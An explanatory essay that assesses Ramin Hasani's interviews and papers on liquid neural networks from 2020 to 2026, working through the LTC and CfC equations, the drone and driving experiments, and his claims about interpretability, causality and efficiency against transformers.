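# Ramin Hasani's interviews on liquid neural networks and the future of AI, 2020 to 2026

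## How liquid neural networks work

Ramin Hasani is a computer scientist who, with Mathias Lechner and others, invented liquid neural networks, a family of small neural networks modelled on the nervous system of a worm. He earned his doctorate at TU Wien in Vienna, worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and has been chief executive of Liquid AI since 2023. He has made large claims for these networks in talks, press interviews and podcasts. He says that people can interpret them, that they capture cause and effect, and that they do more with less computing. These claims rest on a few equations, and Hasani uses "liquid" for several rather different systems, so the interviews are hard to judge without seeing the equations.

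### Why a worm

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. In 2015, during Hasani's doctorate, he and Lechner wanted networks small enough to run on a robot's own processor and still reliable in situations the training data didn't cover. They looked for a model in animal brains and chose *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. In *Intelligence on the Edge*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Hasani said they chose the worm because it was then the only animal whose entire nervous system scientists had mapped, and because, with about 300 nerve cells, it controlled its body better than the robots of the day.

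The third reason was mathematical. Most nerve cells in larger animals communicate in spikes, which are abrupt all-or-nothing pulses, but the worm's cells have graded signals, voltages that rise and fall smoothly. Engineers train neural networks by backpropagation, which calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the final error and requires smooth functions. Equations for graded neurons are smooth, so Hasani and Lechner could train them with the standard tools.

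### The equation

The first liquid network is the liquid time-constant network, or LTC. The name goes back at least to *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2018); the standard account is by Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*. They start from a leaky membrane, whose voltage x drains away at a steady rate while synapses, the connections from other cells, supply a current S: dx/dt = −x/τ + S. They then give the synapse a form from neuroscience, S = f(x,I)(A − x). Putting the two together produces the LTC equation:

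dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x,I)]x + f(x,I)A

- x is the state of the neuron, and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- I is the input, for instance a sensor reading.
- τ is the neuron's time constant without input: the time its state takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its resting level.
- f is a small neural network that holds the trained weights. Its output measures how strongly the input drives the synapse.
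- A is the level towards which the synapse pulls the state.

The model has little else in common with the worm. Hasani and colleagues call it "loosely inspired by biology", and f can be any ordinary neural network.

The network is "liquid" because f appears twice in the equation. The f outside the bracket pulls the state towards A, and the f inside it changes how fast the neuron responds, because the effective time constant is τ/(1 + τf).

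In a single neuron with τ = 1 second, A = 1 and an f that depends only on the input, a weak input might give f = 1. The equation is then dx/dt = −2x + 1, the state settles at 0.5, and the effective time constant is 0.5 seconds. If a stronger input raises f to 4, the equation becomes dx/dt = −5x + 4, the state settles at 0.8, and the time constant falls to 0.2 seconds. Starting from 0.5, the neuron reaches about 0.69 in those 0.2 seconds, which is about 63% of the way to 0.8. When the input weakens again, the neuron takes 0.5 seconds to cover the same fraction of the way back.

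The neuron's parameters, which are τ, A and the weights inside f, stay as they were when training ended. Only the input changes, and with it the value of f. In an older continuous-time network, with the equation dx/dt = −x/τ + f, the same input would change the level at which the neuron settles but leave the time constant at 1 second. The older neuron would also settle at 4 when f is 4, whereas the LTC neuron can never pass A, however strong the input. Hasani and colleagues proved that the state and the time constant are bounded in LTC networks in general.

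Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that a liquid network's parameters stay fixed, as in any other neural network, and only its dynamics respond to the input. He gave the example of a self-driving car caught in rain. The network can filter the camera's input differently when there are drops on the camera than when the view is clear, but it does not retrain itself on the drops. Popular accounts have blurred this distinction. MIT EECS's November 2022 press release, *Solving brain dynamics gives rise to flexible machine-learning models*, described models that "learn on the job", although they do not learn in the sense of changing their weights.

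Neuron counts need similar care, since Hasani often uses them to describe a network's size. In the same interview, he gave a rule of thumb of seven parameters per neuron. That looks low for his best-known example, a driving network with 19 neurons. The rule gives 133 parameters, but the network has 253 synapses with three parameters each, which brings the total to over 750, still tiny for a network.

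In their first accuracy tests, Hasani and colleagues compared LTCs with four other recurrent networks (networks that carry a state from one moment to the next) on seven prediction tasks. The LTC came first on four. Its squared error on road traffic was 0.099, compared with 0.169 for the next best, the widely used long short-term memory network (LSTM). It came last on recognising human activities, though by less than two percentage points. The team warned that LTCs needed a lot of time and memory, and were not the obvious choice for tasks where a network must remember things for a long time.

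### From solver to formula

The differential equation takes a lot of computation because it gives the rate of change at each moment, not the state itself, so a program called a numerical solver has to move the state forward in small steps. The simplest solver multiplies the current rate by the step length and adds the result to the state. For the neuron above, with f = 4 and steps of half a second, the state goes from 0.5 to 1.25, then to 0.13, then to 1.81, swinging further each time around the true value of about 0.8. Steps shorter than 0.4 seconds prevent these growing swings, but in a network with both fast and slow neurons, which mathematicians call a stiff system, every neuron has to use steps short enough for the fastest one.

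Hasani and colleagues therefore wrote their own solver for the LTC, which computes

x(t + Δt) = [x(t) + Δt·f·A] / [1 + Δt(1/τ + f)]

With the same half-second step, it gives 0.71 against a true value of 0.78, which is imprecise but stable. The network still needs several solver steps for every input, and training has to keep all of them in memory. Lechner told Quanta Magazine in 2023 that the driving network worked but was "really slow" (*Researchers Discover a More Flexible Approach to Machine Learning*).

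A closed-form solution removes the steps. It is a formula into which one puts a time t and from which one gets the state at that time. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, published one in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their theorem covers one neuron with one input and no connection back to itself. They first alter the equation by adding a second 1/τ, so that the last term, f·A, becomes (1/τ + f)·A. This lets them collect everything into

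dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)(x − A)

which textbook methods solve exactly, with x₀ as the starting state:

x(t) = A + (x₀ − A)·exp(−t/τ − ∫₀ᵗ f(I(s)) ds)

The neuron in the worked example settled at 0.5 or 0.8, depending on its input. Under the altered equation, it settles at A = 1 for every constant input, and the input affects only how fast it gets there. Hasani and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term may seem to change the dynamics profoundly, but report that it made little difference in their numerical experiments. Later researchers have kept the alteration, which *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) describes as a "structural symmetry assumption".

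There remains the integral, which depends on everything the neuron has received since time zero. If the input stays constant for a stretch and then jumps, the integral is a simple sum, but a real sensor signal may need a great many stretches. So the team replaced the integral with an expression that uses only the present input:

x(t) ≈ A + (x₀ − A)·exp(−[1/τ + f(I(t))]t)·f(−I(t))

They proved, for f between 0 and 1, that the error is never more than |x₀ − A|·exp(−t/τ). With τ = 1 second, that is at most 5% of the initial gap, |x₀ − A|, after three seconds. The bound is of little use near time zero, when it allows an error almost as large as the initial gap. It also applies only to the altered equation. The evidence for the original LTC is a test on one network and one task. The team put the parameters of the trained 19-neuron driving network into the formula, replayed recorded drives, and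 found that the two outputs matched closely, with a mean squared error of 0.006.

The network that people actually train, the closed-form continuous-time network or CfC, is a further step away. The exponential in the formula fades so quickly that backpropagation has little left to work with. The team put a gentler S-shaped curve, the sigmoid σ, in its place, and they replaced the remaining constants and terms with two more trained networks, g and h:

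x(t) = σ(−f(x,I)t)·g(x,I) + [1 − σ(−f(x,I)t)]·h(x,I)

The state is now a blend of g and h. For positive f, it moves towards h over time at a rate set by f. The CfC's general form comes from the derivation, but f, g and h are learned in training. The effect of the replacements varies by task. A network built directly on the formula was better than the CfC at recognising human activities, with 87.0% accuracy against 84.9%, but clearly worse at predicting the movements of a simulated walking robot, with a squared error of 0.948 against 0.643.

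Against networks that use a solver, the gain in speed is real and very uneven:

| Task | CfC | Solver-based network | Minutes per pass through the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activities from phone sensors (accuracy) | 84.9% | 84.6% (latent ODE) | 0.084 against 8.49 |
| Motion of a simulated walker (squared error) | 0.643 | 0.662 (LTC) | 0.08 against 0.78 |
| Handwritten digits, irregularly sampled (accuracy) | 95.4% | 95.7% (ODE-LSTM) | 3.62 against 6.35 |

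The speedup ranges from less than 2 times to about 100 times. The 220-fold speedup that MIT publicised comes from a fourth task, predicting deaths among 8,000 intensive-care patients. It compares the CfC's training speed with that of one class of continuous-time models, and the CfC was about as accurate as its rivals. Accuracy held up on all these tasks, which matters more for Hasani's purposes than the speedup. The tasks are small, though, and none involves generating language.

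### The equation "open since 1907"

Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that a closed-form solution "for this type of equation hasn't existed since 1907", and that his team was the first to solve it, in 2022. He attributed the equation to the French physiologist Louis Lapicque. MIT EECS had also used the 1907 date in its press release.

Lapicque's 1907 model is much simpler than a liquid neuron. *Lapicque's introduction of the integrate-and-fire model neuron (1907)* (Abbott, 1999) describes the membrane in this model as an electric circuit with a capacitor and a resistor in parallel. Lapicque compared the model's predictions with measurements on frog nerves, according to *Lapicque's 1907 paper* (Brunel and van Rossum, 2007). The voltage in such a circuit follows a linear differential equation with a known exact solution, so the model posed no century-old unsolved problem. *Integrate-And-Fire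 Models*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, gives the solution as a formula for a constant current and as an integral for any other.

Hasani's team worked on the LTC equation, which adds a nonlinear synapse to Lapicque's leaky membrane. The synapse comes from later neuroscience, following Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work on ion channels around 1950. In 2020, Hasani and colleagues cited Lapicque for the membrane and other authors for the synapse. In *Liquid Neural Networks*, a 2021 seminar at MIT with Rus, Hasani described both parts more loosely as over a century old.

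The solution is also not exact. The theorem has an "approximately equals" sign in it, and Daniela Rus, the senior author, called the result a "closed form approximation" in MIT's own release. In *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026) also describe the CfC as an approximation, and they credit an exact closed form for LTCs to later work by Cantini and colleagues. The result is respectable, but it is a good deal less than the interviews suggest. It would be fairer to say that Hasani's team found a fast and useful approximation for a simplified form of its own equation, one part of which dates from 1907.

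### Transformers, attention and state-space models

Hasani usually presents liquid networks as an alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. The transformer's central operation, attention, compares every element of a sequence, such as the words of a text, with the others. A text ten times as long therefore needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, while the work of a CfC grows only tenfold. But a transformer can make its comparisons simultaneously during training, whereas a recurrent network has to finish each step before starting the next. State-space models avoid this limit because their update is linear, in the simplest case new x = a·x + b·u, where u is the input. Two such updates combine into one of the same form, so a computer can process many steps in parallel. In the state-space model Mamba, as Razzaq and colleagues recount, the input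 also sets the coefficients, much as it sets the time constant of a liquid neuron. Liquid-S4, which Hasani and others published in 2022, brought the same input dependence from LTCs to an earlier state-space model, S4. The CfC is not linear in this sense and remained hard to run in parallel. In their 2022 paper on the CfC, Hasani and colleagues recommended it for scarce or irregular data, for small devices and for uses where interpretability matters. They recommended transformers for language modelling, where data and computing power are plentiful.

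## What Hasani claimed as a researcher, 2020 to early 2023: interpretability and causality

Before he ran a company, Hasani made most of his claims about liquid networks in press releases accompanying papers. In IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (October 2020), he said that in a network that steered a car, "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". A year later, in MIT News' *These neural networks know what they're doing*, he said that such networks reason causally and that, as a result, "we can know and point out how they function and make decisions". Both ideas were already in the abstract of his dissertation, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), where he called the LTC a dynamic causal model that learns causal relationships from ordinary training data.

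### The car with 19 neurons

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, trained a network to keep a car in its lane using camera images. The first part, a convolutional network, the standard kind for images, passes small filters over each frame and condenses it into 32 numbers. In the second part, 19 liquid neurons with 253 synapses turn those numbers into a steering command. The team arranged these neurons in layers modelled on the worm's, running from sensory neurons through interneurons and command neurons to motor neurons, and left out most of the possible connections. They called this wiring a neural circuit policy, or NCP. The team trained both parts together on many hours of human driving around Boston.

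The system popularly described as driving a car with 19 neurons also relies on a convolutional network. Lechner told IST Austria that the system has 75,000 trainable parameters. The 19 neurons account for roughly 1% of them, and nearly all the rest belong to the convolutional network. Team member Alexander Amini explained in the same release that this network picks out the important parts of the picture. The liquid neurons receive only its 32-number summary.

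Synced (2020) reported that the whole system was still 63 times smaller than a purely convolutional driving network with comparable error. It also reported that the control part was 970 times sparser than an LSTM's, a figure that is hard to reproduce. The LSTM in the team's analysis had 64 cells. With the same 32 inputs, a standard LSTM of that size has 4 × 64 × (64 + 32) = 24,576 connections, about 97 times the NCP's 253.

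In his 2021 seminar with Rus, Hasani described three alternatives that the team compared with the NCP: a purely convolutional network, and two versions of the team's own system in which an LSTM or an older continuous-time network replaced the liquid neurons. The LSTM did best on recorded drives but no longer drove properly on a real car, where the team added increasingly strong random noise to the camera images and counted crashes. Lechner said that noise had become an "insurmountable problem" for the other networks, while NCPs resisted it strongly.

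This is good evidence that the network can cope with a noisy camera, but weaker evidence that it can cope with new roads. The car drove on a private track with narrow lanes and no markings. None of the networks trained on public roads, including the NCP, drove well there, so the team retrained them all on recordings from the track.

Hasani also cites 12 neurons for parking a car and about 30 for flying a drone. The tasks differ too much for the three figures to be read as a scale of how many neurons each skill needs. The parking work goes back to *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018), in which Hasani and others reused the wiring of the circuit that makes the worm back away from a tap. They trained it in simulation and then used it to park a rover robot along a predefined path. The drones had to find their own way from camera images. Like the car, they relied on a convolutional network, which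 the neuron counts for both leave out. In the 2023 drone flights, that network supplied 128 numbers per image.

### What people can read in the network

A network of 19 neurons is small enough for a person to inspect each one. Lechner and colleagues plotted each neuron's output and time constant during a drive, and in the seminar Hasani showed a neuron whose time constant followed the bends, with different values for left and right turns. Nobody had programmed the network to use its timing this way. But such a plot shows only that a neuron varies with the steering. To understand the neuron's role, it would also help to see how the car steers without it. The second half of Hasani's dissertation addresses this kind of question in other recurrent networks using ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a network and measure the loss of accuracy.

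It is also unclear how much of the legibility comes from the liquid equation and how much from the network's small size. One of the team's figures compares 13 NCP neurons with 64 LSTM cells, so the two networks differ in both the kind and number of cells. An LSTM with 13 cells might be just as easy to read. Hasani said in 2020 that this degree of interpretability is impossible for larger deep learning models. If he is right, the driving network is a reason to build small controllers, but not a reason to expect a liquid network with billions of parameters to be legible.

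Hasani's other evidence was the attention map, a picture of which pixels matter most to a network. (It is unrelated to the attention operation in transformers.) His team made these maps with an algorithm called VisualBackProp, which *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, 2023) describes. At each layer of the convolutional network, the algorithm averages the outputs of all the filters into one picture. It enlarges the last layer's picture to the size of the one before, multiplies the two, and repeats this until it reaches the camera image. The pixels that stay bright are the ones the filters respond to at every layer.

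The calculation doesn't use the liquid neurons or the steering command, so a map shows which parts of the image the convolutional network picks out, but not what the 19 neurons do with them. Chahine and colleagues reasonably answer that all their networks had convolutional parts of the same design, so any difference between the maps reflects what each convolutional part learned to extract when trained with its recurrent network. That makes the maps useful for comparing networks, though they still don't explain individual decisions.

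It is also hard to decide what a good map looks like. In 2020 Hasani praised the NCP for focusing on "the curbside and the horizon". In the 2021 seminar he showed a map from the purely convolutional network, which was bright along the sides of the road, and said that this was not the actual cause of good driving because a driver looks ahead. Yet that network kept the car in its lane. Where a human driver looks is a reasonable guess at what matters, but a track without lane markings offers little else to steer by than the edge of the road.

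Chahine and colleagues' 2023 drone flights show most clearly that a network's map may not match its behaviour. In some flights, the map of an LSTM-controlled drone was bright on the target, but the drone still flew off. Varying the brightness, contrast and framing of the training images greatly improved the maps of all the networks, but even then not all the networks flew well in new places.

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao, Hasani and colleagues later called for a formal and quantitative account of interpretability. They used decision trees to find out which factors the neurons of compact networks represent. This supports the 2020 claim better than the maps do, though again only for small networks.

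### The argument from dynamic causal models

Hasani told MIT News that the attention maps from the driving study were "a cool observation, but we didn't quantify it", and that the team therefore looked for the mathematics behind them. Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues published the result in 2021 as *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*.

Their argument rests on dynamic causal models, which Karl Friston and colleagues introduced in 2003 and which neuroscientists use to study how brain regions influence one another. In the simplest case, with one state x and one input I, such a model is

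dx/dt = (a + bI)x + cI

Here a is the effect of the state on itself, b is how much the input changes that effect, and c is the direct effect of the input on the state. Vorbach and colleagues treat b and c as the places where interventions enter the model. An intervention is a deliberate change to a system, and interventions separate causal questions from statistical ones. Someone can predict storms by watching a barometer, but would have to move the needle by hand to learn that it doesn't cause them.

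An LTC neuron fits this form. If f is wI, where w is a weight, the LTC equation becomes dx/dt = (−1/τ − wI)x + wAI, so a = −1/τ, b = −w and c = wA. Vorbach and colleagues derive the matching terms for a more realistic f. They add that the equation has a unique solution, so the present state and the inputs determine the future state. From these two properties they conclude that an LTC is a dynamic causal model, and that training it on demonstrations can produce a causal model of the task.

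The mathematics is sound, but liquid networks are not the only ones that pass the test. Vorbach and colleagues contrast the LTC with a neural ODE of the form dx/dt = f(x), which fails because it has no input. A network that flies a drone from camera images must have one. An older continuous-time network, dx/dt = −x/τ + tanh(ux + wI + k), has an input I and trained numbers u, w and k. Its solution is also unique, and the same derivatives give c = w(1 − f²) and b = −2uwf(1 − f²), where f is the tanh term. Neither is zero in general, so this network passes too. Vorbach and colleagues grant that the LSTM's gates could count as implicit interventions and say only that they have no direct way to prove it.

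The more serious gap is that a network can have terms for cause and effect without having the right values in them. The proof concerns how the input affects the network's own neurons. The network has to learn from training which causes matter in the forest, such as the target and not the light behind it, and no theorem guarantees that it will, so the case for causality depends on the experiments. Chahine and colleagues describe one way training can go wrong. In a recording of a drone flying forward, the scenery always comes closer, so a network may learn to fly forward because the scenery is approaching rather than because the target is still far away.

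### Drones in simulation

Vorbach and colleagues trained networks to fly simulated drones in a redwood forest and a residential neighbourhood, using a path-planning program as the teacher. The drones had to reach a red cube less than 25 metres away, chase a moving target, or "hike" along a series of markers. The comparison networks were an LSTM, two other continuous-time networks (the ODE-RNN and the CT-GRU) and a purely convolutional network without memory. The team gave the networks similar numbers of trainable parameters, so the test compared their designs rather than their compactness. Each network made 50 flights in each condition.

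| Task and conditions | NCP success | Best other network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, clear | 48% | 40% (CT-GRU) |
| Fixed target, fog | 40% | 22% (LSTM) |
| Fixed target, light rain | 52% | 60% (CT-GRU) |
| Fixed target, heavy rain | 60% | 32% (CT-GRU) |
| Fixed target, partly hidden | 32% | 28% (CT-GRU) |
| Chase, clear | 78% | 66% (LSTM) |
| Chase, fog | 52% | 62% (LSTM) |
| Chase, light rain | 84% | 62% (ODE-RNN) |
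| Chase, heavy rain | 54% | 44% (LSTM and ODE-RNN) |
| Hiking, clear | 30% | 4% (ODE-RNN) |

The NCP came first in eight of the ten conditions, but with 50 flights each, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 10 or 12 percentage points. That leaves four clear wins: the fixed target in fog and in heavy rain, the chase in light rain, and the hike. MIT News gave chasing a target through a rainstorm as an example of the NCP's superiority, but its lead in the heavy-rain chase was five flights out of 50. The NCP also reached the fixed target more often in heavy rain than in clear weather. If rain makes the task harder, this suggests that the figures are noisy.

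Hasani told MIT News that NCPs were the only networks to attend to the object of interest in every environment. But the CT-GRU, whose maps lacked the NCP's focus on the target, came within four flights of the NCP in clear weather and beat it in light rain. The CT-GRU should have done much worse if success depended on that attention.

### Flights in new surroundings

The 2023 study is stronger because the drones were real and the surroundings changed. Chahine and colleagues recorded a human pilot flying a drone towards objects in a wood, trained six kinds of network on the recordings, and had each one fly a drone to a red camping chair about 10 metres away. They ran 40 flights per network in each of four places: the training site, another part of the wood, a lawn on the MIT campus, and a brick patio with other chairs, some of them also red.

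| Place | CfC | NCP | LSTM | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training site | 85% | 100% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| Another part of the wood | 95% | 95% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Lawn | 90% | 57.5% | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| Patio | 67.5% | 52.5% | 27.5% | 25% |

From 20 metres, twice the training distance, the CfC reached the chair in nine of ten flights, the NCP in five and the LSTM in none. On a course with three chairs and several decoys, the CfC completed 14 of 20 runs, more than twice as many as the LSTM. It also followed a moving chair for an average of 8.8 checkpoints, compared with 5.8 for the LSTM.

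These large differences support Hasani's claim that a liquid network can keep working in places unlike its training data. They don't support the team's statement that only liquid networks are this robust, since the LSTM did slightly better than the NCP on the lawn. The differences also fit the causal theory less well than the paper suggests. Vorbach and colleagues proved their result for the LTC equation, which the NCP uses, but the CfC was the network that stood out in new surroundings, and the team had replaced much of that equation in it with trained parts.

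A network can cope with new scenery for reasons other than causal knowledge. One that simply flew towards anything red would have done well on the lawn, though the red decoys on the patio make that explanation less likely. Stability may also play a part. In February 2023 Hasani told Quanta Magazine that the newest networks were unusually stable even with enormous inputs. Sriram Sankaranarayanan, a computer scientist who had externally reviewed Hasani's dissertation, said that this stability came from their structure. Glare or noise may well disrupt a network less if its state stays within bounds, whether or not it has learned what causes what.

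The best evidence for causal learning is the tests in which the team changed the target. They turned the chair, hid half of it behind a curtain and moved it around, and the liquid networks often still reached or followed it. These changes are interventions in the ordinary sense, and the drone's response suggests that its flight depended on the chair. But the LSTM also followed the moving chair, though not as far, so the flights show a difference of degree and not a division between causal and non-causal networks.

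Chahine and colleagues answer that they mainly wanted to know whether a network had understood its task from only unlabelled video and the pilot's commands, not to study "causality in the abstract". The usual causal methods need a known structure or a few well-defined variables, and raw camera images provide neither. They also point to the LSTM that detected the chair and flew away. In their view, a liquid network coordinates perception and control better because it shapes the convolutional filters during training and then makes better use of what they detect. This claim is narrower than a claim of causal reasoning, and the flights support it fairly well.

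Later work has extended the result without settling the question of causality. Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, trained liquid networks only on simulated indoor flights and then flew a real drone outdoors through courses with several targets. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026), which covers causal navigation in general, including work with continuous-time networks, notes that researchers have tested most methods only in simulation. It adds that they typically use the causal part in training or in making decisions offline, not to adapt a robot's behaviour as it moves.

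Hasani was more cautious about the 2023 drone flights than he had been about the simulations. In Robohub's *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, he said that the experiments covered "controlled and straightforward scenarios" and that more complex reasoning had to be tested before anyone could safely deploy such systems.

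## What he claimed as a founder, 2023 to early 2025: white-box AI that could replace transformers

Hasani traces his company to the closed-form paper of November 2022, which removed the slow numerical solver and made much larger liquid networks look possible. In March 2023 he, Lechner, Amini and Rus founded Liquid AI out of Rus's laboratory at MIT. He later said in Digital Disruption's *CEO of Liquid AI Ramin Hasani Says a Worm Is Changing the Future...* that the founding idea was to ask what billions of neurons could do if 19 can drive a car.

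In December 2023, Liquid AI (2023) announced $37.6 million in seed funding and a plan to build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that customers adapt to their own tasks. The company promised to go beyond GPTs (generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT) with a framework that "leads to causality, interpretability, and efficiency".

Hasani's question leaves out that the 19 neurons took their input from a convolutional network, and that steering a car is, as he told Digital Disruption himself, a "very simple kind of application" next to language. He added that differential equations become very hard to run as a network grows, so Liquid AI could not scale up just by adding more worm-inspired neurons. When the company released its first models in September 2024, it explained in *Liquid Foundation Models* that the name "Liquid" "pays homage to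 our roots". Input dependence is the main feature these models share with the early networks.

### The interviews

Hasani gave his first long podcast interview as a founder in April 2024, on This Week in Startups (*Liquid AI's Ramin Hasani on liquid neural networks, AI advancement*). According to the show's summary, Liquid AI wanted to make AI easier to explain and control by bridging the gap between statistical and causal models. The summary also describes liquid networks as continuing to learn after training, the same confusion that MIT's press release had caused. One chapter covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, with speculation about its market value and who might build it first.

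On a 2024 conference panel that Forbes published, Hasani said he wanted to "build an AGI that we can understand", though he expected it to take time and didn't want to add to the hype. He also said that a liquid system is "always fully understandable", however large it grows. This went further than his 2020 claim that the driving network was legible in a way larger deep learning models could not be.

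In October 2024 he discussed possible uses of liquid networks in SCSP's *Episode 60* (2024), part of the NatSec Tech podcast, ahead of a robotics summit. Agentic's *Move Aside DeepSeek, Here's Liquid AI, a $2B LLM Startup from MIT* (2025) emphasized small models and included a chapter on reducing the cost of intelligence to zero. Hasani made his fullest case for replacing transformers in the Digital Disruption episode, released in March 2025. He said in it that the company was one year and ten months old, which puts the recording in about January.

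### The white-box argument

Hasani starts from control theory, the branch of engineering for making machines behave as their designers want. An autopilot, for example, measures an aircraft's altitude, compares it with a target and adjusts the controls. Engineers can calculate in advance whether the aircraft will settle at the target or keep swinging around it. Hasani told Digital Disruption that control theory offers 200 years of such knowledge, and that it informs the mathematics of liquid foundation models (LFMs).

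He concludes from this that developers can pause training at any moment, take a copy of the model, examine each layer as a controller, and then direct how the model develops. After release, he says, they can trace a mistake or a hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) to its cause. He calls this "white box intelligence".

He contrasted it with work on transformers, which he described as black boxes made of matrix multiplications. Researchers open one up, look at how a certain neuron behaves and hope to understand a little, which he found "very ad hoc". As an example, he said that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had put about 25% of the organisation's staff as working on interpretability. Hasani thought it better to start from mathematics that people already understood. He considered this essential for AI agents, models that act on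 a user's behalf, for instance by booking travel. He said that people want such systems to be "100% controlled by us", and that the only way to achieve this is to replace the black box with a white one.

Hasani had already claimed in 2020 that his networks were interpretable, but his evidence then came from looking at the behaviour of single neurons, a method he now considered ad hoc. That method was practical with 19 neurons but not with billions, so he needed another basis for the claim. Causality, his second argument as a researcher, was still in the launch statement but does not come up in the Digital Disruption interview.

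### What control theory can and can't show

Some of what Hasani describes is possible with any neural network. Developers routinely save copies of transformers during training and examine them, so the advantage of a liquid model must be in what they can calculate from the copy.

Engineers can calculate how long a simple linear layer retains an input and whether its state stays within bounds. In the simplest state-space model, new x = a·x + b·u, both depend on the coefficient a. If a is 0.9, an input loses a tenth of its remaining influence at every step and has less than 10% left after 22 steps. If a is above 1, the influence grows without limit. A layer can have millions of such units, and the same calculation applies to each.

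Input dependence makes this harder. Liquid AI describes the basic units of its models as "adaptive linear operators whose actions are determined by inputs", so the coefficients change from step to step. It is then no longer enough to check that every setting is stable on its own. Suppose a layer keeps two numbers, x and y, and the input selects one of two rules:

- Rule 1: the new x is 2y, and the new y is 0.
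- Rule 2: the new y is 2x, and the new x is 0.

Either rule, applied twice in a row, reduces both numbers to zero. But if the input alternates between the rules, starting from x = 0 and y = 1, the state goes to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and keeps doubling. Designers can prevent this, for example by updating each number without using the others and keeping every coefficient between −0.99 and 0.99. The state then stays bounded in a layer of any size, as long as the inputs are bounded. Hasani and colleagues had proved a similar bound for LTCs, and this is the kind of control-theory result that still holds at billions of parameters.

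It is a useful property, but it doesn't explain decisions. A model can give a false answer even when every layer is stable. An autopilot is easy to analyse because its designers know which number is the altitude and which is the target. In a language model, training produces the numbers in each layer, and nobody has decided what they should stand for. Control theory might show that a word still affects the state 10,000 words later, but not whether that effect preserves someone's name, reflects a grammatical pattern or is the start of an error. To trace a hallucination to its cause, developers would have to find out what the numbers represent, which is the same problem interpretability researchers face with transformers.

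The two kinds of model also differ less than Hasani suggests. Attention calculates weights from the input and then takes a weighted sum, so it too is a linear operation with coefficients that depend on the input. If this form made a model a white box, a large part of every transformer would be one. Liquid AI itself says that its framework covers "a wide range of existing computational units in deep learning".

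To support this argument, developers would need to use control theory to find the cause of a language model's wrong answer, correct it and show that the correction worked. In its September 2024 release, Liquid AI said that it could analyse the dynamics of LFMs with classical signal-processing methods and probe their internals, but it gave no example. It also kept the models closed to protect its lead over competitors, so outside researchers couldn't test the claim.

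Control over agents also does not depend entirely on understanding them. Whatever an agent's architecture, a company can limit which accounts the agent may use, require a person to approve payments and log every action. Hasani's "only way" is too strong because these measures give some control, though well short of full control. Even an agent whose inner workings were well understood would need them.

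### Feedback and hallucination

On the Forbes panel, Hasani gave a second reason to expect liquid models to be more reliable. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and in his view this produces a "hallucination engine". Fine-tuning, a later stage of training on labelled examples, then guides the model towards correct answers. He argued that fine-tuning has a limited effect in a transformer because information flows through it only from input to output. Liquid networks have feedback, as the brain does, and he expected this to give much better control over hallucination.

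His account of training is fair, if provocative. His argument from feedback is weaker, partly because a transformer also has some feedback, since it reads each word it has written before it produces the next. More importantly, feedback in control engineering usually involves a measurement. A thermostat can correct a room's temperature because it has a thermometer. The feedback in a recurrent network carries the network's own earlier state, which contains no independent check on whether a statement is true. A recurrent model trained to predict the next token would still learn to produce likely text. Looking up facts, or running a calculation and reading the result, is closer to taking a measurement, and a transformer can do that too.

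### Linear cost and the thousandfold saving

Hasani's case for efficiency starts from a real weakness of transformers: attention takes a lot of computation on long texts. He told Digital Disruption that a liquid model's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input. He put the saving in developing a model at ten times, and said it could reach a thousand times with longer inputs. The range of 10 to 1,000 did not always refer to the same quantity. On the earlier Forbes panel, it was the gain in speed when a model is in use. In the later interview, he applied it to computation and then to memory.

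A rough count shows when such savings are possible. For a text of n tokens, with each token represented by d numbers, the comparisons in one standard transformer layer take about 2n²d multiplications. Everything else in the layer takes about 12nd², which grows only in proportion to the text. The comparisons therefore become the larger part only when n exceeds 6d. With d = 3,000, a plausible value for a model with three billion parameters, that happens at 18,000 tokens. If a new architecture removed the comparisons altogether and put nothing in their place, it would reduce the arithmetic by these factors:

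| Length of text | Greatest possible saving |
|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 1.2 times |
| 32,000 tokens | 2.8 times |
| 162,000 tokens | 10 times |
| 1 million tokens | 57 times |
| 18 million tokens | 1,000 times |

The first LFMs accepted 32,000 tokens, and at that length linear scaling alone could not have produced even the bottom of Hasani's range. Running time also depends on how fast a chip moves data, so real speedups can be larger or smaller than these figures. But a tenfold saving in training on texts of ordinary length would have to come mostly from other sources, such as better data or a model that needs fewer parameters. Hasani credited Liquid AI's learning algorithms and data selection as well as its architecture.

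The figure for memory depends on what one counts. A transformer stores some numbers for every token it has read, and this store, the KV cache, grows with the text. Suppose a model's weights take 6 gigabytes and the cache adds 0.1 megabytes per token. At 32,000 tokens the cache reaches 3.2 gigabytes, so a model that needed no cache would use 6 gigabytes instead of 9.2. Saving that third or so could determine whether a model fits on a phone. A factor of 1,000 is conceivable only for the cache alone, or for extremely long texts.

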